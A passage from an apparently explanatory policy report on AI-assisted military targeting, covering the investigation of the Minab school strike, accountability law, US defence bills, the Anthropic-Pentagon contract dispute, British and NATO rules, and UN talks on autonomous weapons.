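In July, the Pentagon said publicly that "the investigation is ongoing". President Trump first said he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, and later said that old intelligence or a mistake was possible. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but that as of early July nobody had ordered the third. In that stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally goes through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

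The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, seven and a half months after the strike, advisers to the defence secretary told staff that the report would be withheld until after the elections of 3 November, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). AP notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

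Taking longer is arguably justified this time, since the failures go back years and involve several agencies. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. Investigators could have warned other staffs about the database within days and decided later who was to blame. That warning would have been valuable because, according to CNN's sources, the bypassed alerts concerned other targets too. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites an official count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days. If one in a thousand had a similarly outdated label, about 13 other strikes would deserve the same investigation.

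The Pentagon defends its AI tools in general. In written testimony to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, described Maven as technology built to "amplify human judgment" and said the Iran campaign was validating the approach. Oliverio reported that critics at the September hearing doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control. The Minab case supports the critics only in part. Reviewers had about seven years to act on the analyst's note, and the administration spent weeks planning the opening strikes, so nobody had to identify this building in 90 seconds. The number of targets could still explain why rechecking old entries seemed too slow.

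### Which check should have caught the error

The first opportunity was in 2019, when somebody should have passed the analyst's note to the people who maintained the target database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such doubts and what happens to a target once they do, and requested answers by 14 August.

Even without the note, staff should have caught the error when they confirmed what the building was before the strike. The fence, the school's separate entrance and its website all existed by then, so a recent image or a web search could have raised doubts. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) emphasises in its discussion of Minab, and it is hard to call a check that requires so little effort unfeasible.

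US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, nobody outside knows whether the review included vetting. Commanders are mainly at fault if analysts skipped this step. If analysts vetted the school and still approved it as a target, they may have checked the old label against the same old database, and making vetting compulsory wouldn't have helped.

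The no-strike list and the damage estimate were weaker safeguards here, because an outdated military label can mislead both.

Confirming the building's use is therefore the strongest candidate, but the public record lacks most of what an investigator would need to settle the question, including what the reviewers saw, how long they spent, which software proposed or ranked the building, and who dismissed the warnings. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. That would be a good use of AI, but it would have helped at Minab only if commanders had taken its warnings more seriously than they reportedly took the existing ones.

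### Cuts to the civilian harm offices

In late 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help the armed forces avoid harming civilians and learn from mistakes. AP reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth sharply reduced its size after taking office in 2025. Wes Bryant, who joined the centre in 2024 and led its work on assessing civilian harm, said the cuts ended its effort to update the no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official called the Minab strike a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

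The cuts can't have caused the original error, which was years old. Bryant himself says officials already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there. The cuts did remove people whose job was to find such errors, though nobody can show that the centre would have checked this building before the war. The shortage of targeting staff also predates Hegseth. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could hardly find people for such jobs in 2017 because the field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism.

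The reductions also affect efforts to prevent a similar strike. In a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators asked the department for a plan to prevent one and questioned whether it had enough targeting staff, training and technical safeguards. The centre would have been an obvious place to carry out such a plan.

### Who answers for a mistake

The Cove takes Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I as the legal basis for accountability in AI-assisted strikes. Under these articles, commanders must prevent, stop and report breaches of the law by the people under them. They can be responsible for a breach if they had information that should have alerted them to it beforehand and didn't do everything feasible to prevent it.

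Criminal liability for a mistaken strike is narrower. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An officer who honestly believed that a school was a naval building had no such intention. And if no subordinate committed a crime, a commander can hardly be guilty of failing to prevent one. The legal test for the decision is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, even if the result was terrible.

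At Minab, that information reportedly included the warnings. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a prosecutor might argue that bypassing the warnings went beyond an honest mistake. The argument would depend on who saw the warnings and what they contained. Military law can also punish neglect of duty as a lesser offence, and a state owes reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty.

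Critics of human review object that it gives the armed forces someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An Army board wanted to reprimand an officer for the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18, although he had acted as the Army had trained him to. A sailor who launches a missile at coordinates from headquarters can't know that an analyst questioned the target seven years earlier, and punishing the sailor wouldn't correct the database.

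One reply is that the armed forces can assign responsibility for each step before anything goes wrong. For System C, a named official could answer for the register of protected sites and have to accept or reject each objection from an analyst within a week. The head of testing would sign for the error rates, and the nominating officer would sign to confirm that at least one source was independent of the software. The commander would still answer for the strike as a whole, including any warning unresolved when it was approved. The Cove's draft procedures similarly name an authority for each check and for the review afterwards.

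This reply is convincing as long as the people named can act on their duties. If an official is responsible for an old database but has no staff to correct it and no say over when it is replaced, naming that official only adds someone to blame. The official also needs the power to block a doubtful target until someone has resolved the objection, even in the last week before a war.

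## Who can make human review binding

The Department of Defense wrote most of the US rules on human review for itself. Officers have to obey Directive 3000.09, but the department can loosen it without approval from outside the executive branch, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. In June 2026 the president issued NSPM-11, which ordered the department to update the directive. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". If so, the department has little reason to define its own duties precisely.

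People who want a firmer requirement have tried to put it in a law, a supplier's contract, the policies of allied governments, or a treaty. These differ in who would have to agree to loosen the rule.

| Where the rule stands | Who can loosen it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, mainly through money and hearings |
| Supplier's contract | The supplier and the department together; either can also walk away | The supplier, by refusing service or suing |
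| National or alliance policy | The ministry that wrote it, or all NATO members together | The ministry's own officials; allies can withhold their forces |
| Treaty | Its member states together; one state can usually leave after giving notice | Other member states, mostly by diplomatic pressure |

### Laws already in force

So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that, under the defence law for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days if it waives the senior review for an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length. The law doesn't require an update if the Pentagon later extends the waiver. A 90-day waiver for System B,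 the searching munition, could therefore be extended to three years without a second notice.

The same law requires a team led by the Pentagon's AI office to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027. The team must set up a process for approving use cases and base the depth of each assessment on the risk of the use. By January 2028 the department must assess every "major" system, meaning one with at least 500 users a year. System C, the building-ranking software, would fall below that threshold if only 40 targeting officers used it, even if many people lived near its targets. Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the team will decide how good a model has to be.

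### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress wanted to limit what the armed forces may do. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation. It would also have barred the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Its effect on System B would depend on what "authorisation" means. The munition would be illegal if a person must approve each target, but the rule would add little to the directive if ordering the launch is enough.

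Definitions in such bills need the same care. One proposal in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while another keeps the directive's "select and engage". Because it uses "or", the first definition could cover an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, which engages the target on its own after a pilot selects it.

The proposals with the best chance of becoming law were in the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican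 majority accepted it.

The Senate version would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's own standard. It would also have to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The text then lists what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators;
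- a way to intervene or end an action;
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- compliance with the law, the rules of engagement and the department's policy.

The committee would also write testing standards and the existing senior review into law. It would create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that soldiers at one base could learn of a near miss with System A, the base-defence gun, at another. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the year's budget request from the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds.

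Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the proposed text would essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited.

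The Arms Control Association sees the list of features as an attempt to explain what human judgment involves. But the list covers only what the equipment must make possible, not how carefully an officer must use it. An officer could approve forty of System C's buildings in a minute on a screen that has every listed feature.

Some items would be hard for System B to meet. Nobody can stop it after launch, so the department would have to argue that the timer that disarms it after 30 minutes counts as a way to end an action. Keeping records would also be hard, because a munition that hits a tank destroys its own memory. It would have to transmit a record of why it selected the target before impact, over a link that the enemy may be jamming.

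The Senate text also doesn't mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and Basumallik and colleagues think it's unclear whether the waiver would survive. An official can't normally waive a statute unless Congress has allowed it. Congress might therefore abolish the waiver by accident, or leave lawyers still disputing whether it applies when a war starts.

The House version, which passed on 22 July, would let the department write more of the rules itself. The department would have a year to update its policy, compared with 90 days under NSPM-11. The updated policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

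The House would also extend the rules to software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. That describes System C. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change". He said ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while nobody can easily see how an AI system reached the same decision.

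The House text would therefore cover more software, and the Senate text would impose firmer duties. Combining the two would do more for System C than either alone, because the department could satisfy the House version with weak rules and the Senate's list was written mainly for systems that apply force.

### Where the defence bill stands

The full Senate never passed its committee's version. On 14 July a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators instead worked from the committee's text and the House bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. Both chambers still have to pass it, and the president has to sign it.

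The committee's short announcement doesn't list which provisions on autonomous weapons or targeting software survived, so the duties above may change or disappear. The contents of the U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) list some smaller items. One section concerns the availability of the operational test office's annual reports, which the office had removed from its website by the end of July. Another sets standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, a description that could fit System A.

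### How firm a statute would be

The best reason for a statute is that a defence secretary can't repeal it. Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 update, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that timing matters too, because once a weapon is in production, companies and units depend on it and commanders adapt their plans to it. A stop button, for example, is much easier to require before the army has bought 10,000 munitions without one.

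The main objection to legislation is that Congress writes slowly and may get the technology wrong. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports legislation but expects it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. But the law would also lapse if Congress were too busy or divided to renew it. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year and can already use it to amend the law, so an expiry date seems unnecessary.

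A precise rule can also miss its purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react quickly would be exempt. The group wants to make human involvement the default and keep full autonomy for exceptional missions. The minimum would force a change to System B, which currently gives nobody five seconds to look at a vehicle. The exemption would probably cover System A. If Congress applied the same minimum to System C, one officer could legally approve 1,000 buildings in 83 minutes. Even the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza were four times as long as the proposed minimum.

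Enforcement is the other weakness. American judges rarely examine military targeting. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to hear a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a US drone strike, because it considered such decisions a matter for the elected branches. Congress would have to enforce the law itself, and its usual tools are modest. For example, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would withhold a quarter of one Pentagon office's travel budget until the department delivers a missile defence report required by an earlier defence law. A penalty like that may get a report written, but it is less likely to change how a commander fights a war.

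Even so, a statute would give Congress a definite legal requirement to ask about. At a hearing, a senator could ask for the record of System B's target selection and expect the department to produce it or admit that it had broken the law. Under the directive alone, the department could reply that it had changed the policy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits, since the armed forces don't make most of their own AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepted this wording could no longer use its own policy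 to forbid a lawful use.

Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he didn't oppose them permanently. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

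The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Elected officials and the commanders under them, unlike a company, answer for those decisions. A supplier that can refuse a use might also do so during a crisis, or interpret an unclear term more strictly than the officers who rely on the software.

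On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The designation can stop defence contractors from using the company's products in military work, so it threatened Anthropic with far larger losses than the end of one contract.

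The company sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while that case continued. The judges gave more weight to the government's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

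Neither ruling decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. If the company finally won, there would be limits on how officials may punish a supplier that refuses the government's terms. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, and other suppliers were willing to sell.

### What other suppliers accepted

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly agreed in February to let the department use its models for any lawful purpose on classified networks. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that it had kept its own limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes automated decisions.

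OpenAI published part of the contract, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each engagement, so on a literal reading this clause forbids rather little. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so loosening the directive later wouldn't weaken the contract. It also said that it would run the models only on its own cloud system, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved. A munition like System B, which can't depend on a cloud connection, would be hard to build that way.

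These technical restrictions may be more useful than the promise. If the software isn't on the munition, nobody has to interpret a clause about autonomy. But the restrictions last only as long as the arrangement, and the next contract may let the department install a model on its own hardware.

There are good reasons to let a supplier set conditions. Its engineers know how the model fails, and the company can refuse a use years before Congress agrees on a definition. An ammunition maker would also be expected to warn an army that wanted to fire shells from the wrong gun. But private terms differ between companies and change with their managers, and the people affected by them have no vote. The department can also choose the least demanding supplier, which gives the others a commercial reason to loosen their conditions.

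Contracts are a particularly poor way to govern output review. A supplier usually can't see how officers use its model on a classified network, so it won't know whether they check a building for 25 minutes or 20 seconds. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons didn't cover work like System C's, because an officer formally approves each strike. The armed forces reportedly used Claude to help process targets in Iran even while they and Anthropic were fighting over the contract.

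NSPM-11 has since barred suppliers from disabling or materially changing such systems without the government's approval. That protects soldiers from losing a tool in combat. It also leaves a supplier with little power after delivering the model, so any condition would have to be in the contract from the start.

### What Britain and NATO require

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Its standard of "appropriate human oversight" is about as flexible as the American standard of appropriate human judgment. The two policies differ more in which systems they cover and who has to approve those systems.

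JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including software that never releases a weapon. Each major part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of a system throughout its life, and the greater the risk, the more senior the person who has to approve it. System C would need an assessment and a named person responsible for it, which US policy doesn't clearly require. If the army moved System A next to a civilian airport, a more senior official could have to approve it because of the higher risk. The gun would remain exempt from senior review under the American directive.

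The American rules are stricter in other ways. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon, which the British government has preferred not to do. The directive also requires two rounds of approval by specified top officials, and the department must report waivers to Congress. In Britain, much would depend on how a project team rates its own risks. A team that rated System B's risk as moderate might avoid the most senior approval, but an American programme manager could not honestly call the same munition exempt.

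Britain has also said since 2022 that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. It defines these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. US policy includes no such promise. But Britain's promise may exclude fewer weapons than it seems to, because a commander who limits System B to two models of tank, 25 square kilometres and 30 minutes might well count as involved.

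NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. They overlap heavily with the Pentagon's five principles from 2020, but NATO adds lawfulness as a separate principle and puts more emphasis on people being able to understand a system. Governability includes appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. NATO has no equivalent of the American senior review, and no NATO official can stop a member from fielding a weapon.

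The obvious criticism of all these documents is that the governments that wrote them can rewrite them. JSP 936 binds people who work for the Ministry of Defence, much as the directive binds American officers, but a future ministry could weaken it without a vote in Parliament. The best argument for this kind of rule is that it can be detailed and still stay current, because a ministry can change its instructions in weeks when testers discover a new way for a detector to fail.

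Allies can enforce their own standards by refusing missions. In coalition operations, governments often keep the right to refuse a mission for their own forces, and send an officer to headquarters to exercise it. Suppose an American staff uses System C to find a building and asks a British crew to attack it. The British officer can ask for the original images and the date of the no-strike list, and refuse if the Americans can offer only the system's rank and score for the building. A refusal protects the building only if the coalition needs the British aircraft, because otherwise an American crew could take the mission. Still, a staff that regularly works with allies has a reason to keep files that satisfy the strictest of them.

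### The UN negotiations

A treaty could bind rivals as well as allies. For about a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

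By 2025 their experts had a draft, known as the rolling text because the chair kept revising it. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons, which states would secure through measures such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. System B already has such limits. In September 2025, 42 states, not including the United States, Russia or China, declared that the text was a good enough basis for negotiating an instrument.

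The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". It has also argued that the existing law of armed conflict is adequate, and in 2023 it promoted a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and rejects new binding rules.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but in a 2022 paper it described the unacceptable ones very narrowly. They would have to be lethal, operate without any human control, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions. System B doesn't learn in flight, so it would fall outside the ban even if it met the other four.

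The experts' mandate ended with a review conference in Geneva, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and that talks ran into Saturday morning. Russia then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle the instrument's content or legal status.

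CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both attribute the weak result to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The instrument could still become a binding protocol at a later meeting, but the states that resisted in November could block it there too.

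The strongest argument for a treaty is that no army wants to accept limits that its enemies ignore. If a rival's munitions attack without waiting for approval, a commander will find it hard to keep a slower system. A treaty could reduce that pressure if each side could check that the other was complying, but this is much harder for software than for missiles. Inspectors can count launchers from satellite images, but they can't see whether a gun like System A waits for a soldier's approval, and an engineer could change that setting the day after an inspection. Records of target selection might help investigators after an attack, but few armies would show them to an enemy.

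A treaty might also do little even if every state complied. If it required judgment and control appropriate to the context, each government would still decide what was appropriate for its own weapons. The more precise parts of the draft, such as limits on area and duration, would be more useful, because an outsider could sometimes tell that a state had broken them. For example, a state whose munition attacked a vehicle 200 kilometres from any battle, a week after launch, would probably have broken both limits.

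The states that want binding rules could leave the consensus process. Other groups of states did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons would not bind those three countries, whose weapons worry campaigners most. It could still affect the United States if allies that joined it refused to let American forces store such weapons on their territory or launch them from it.
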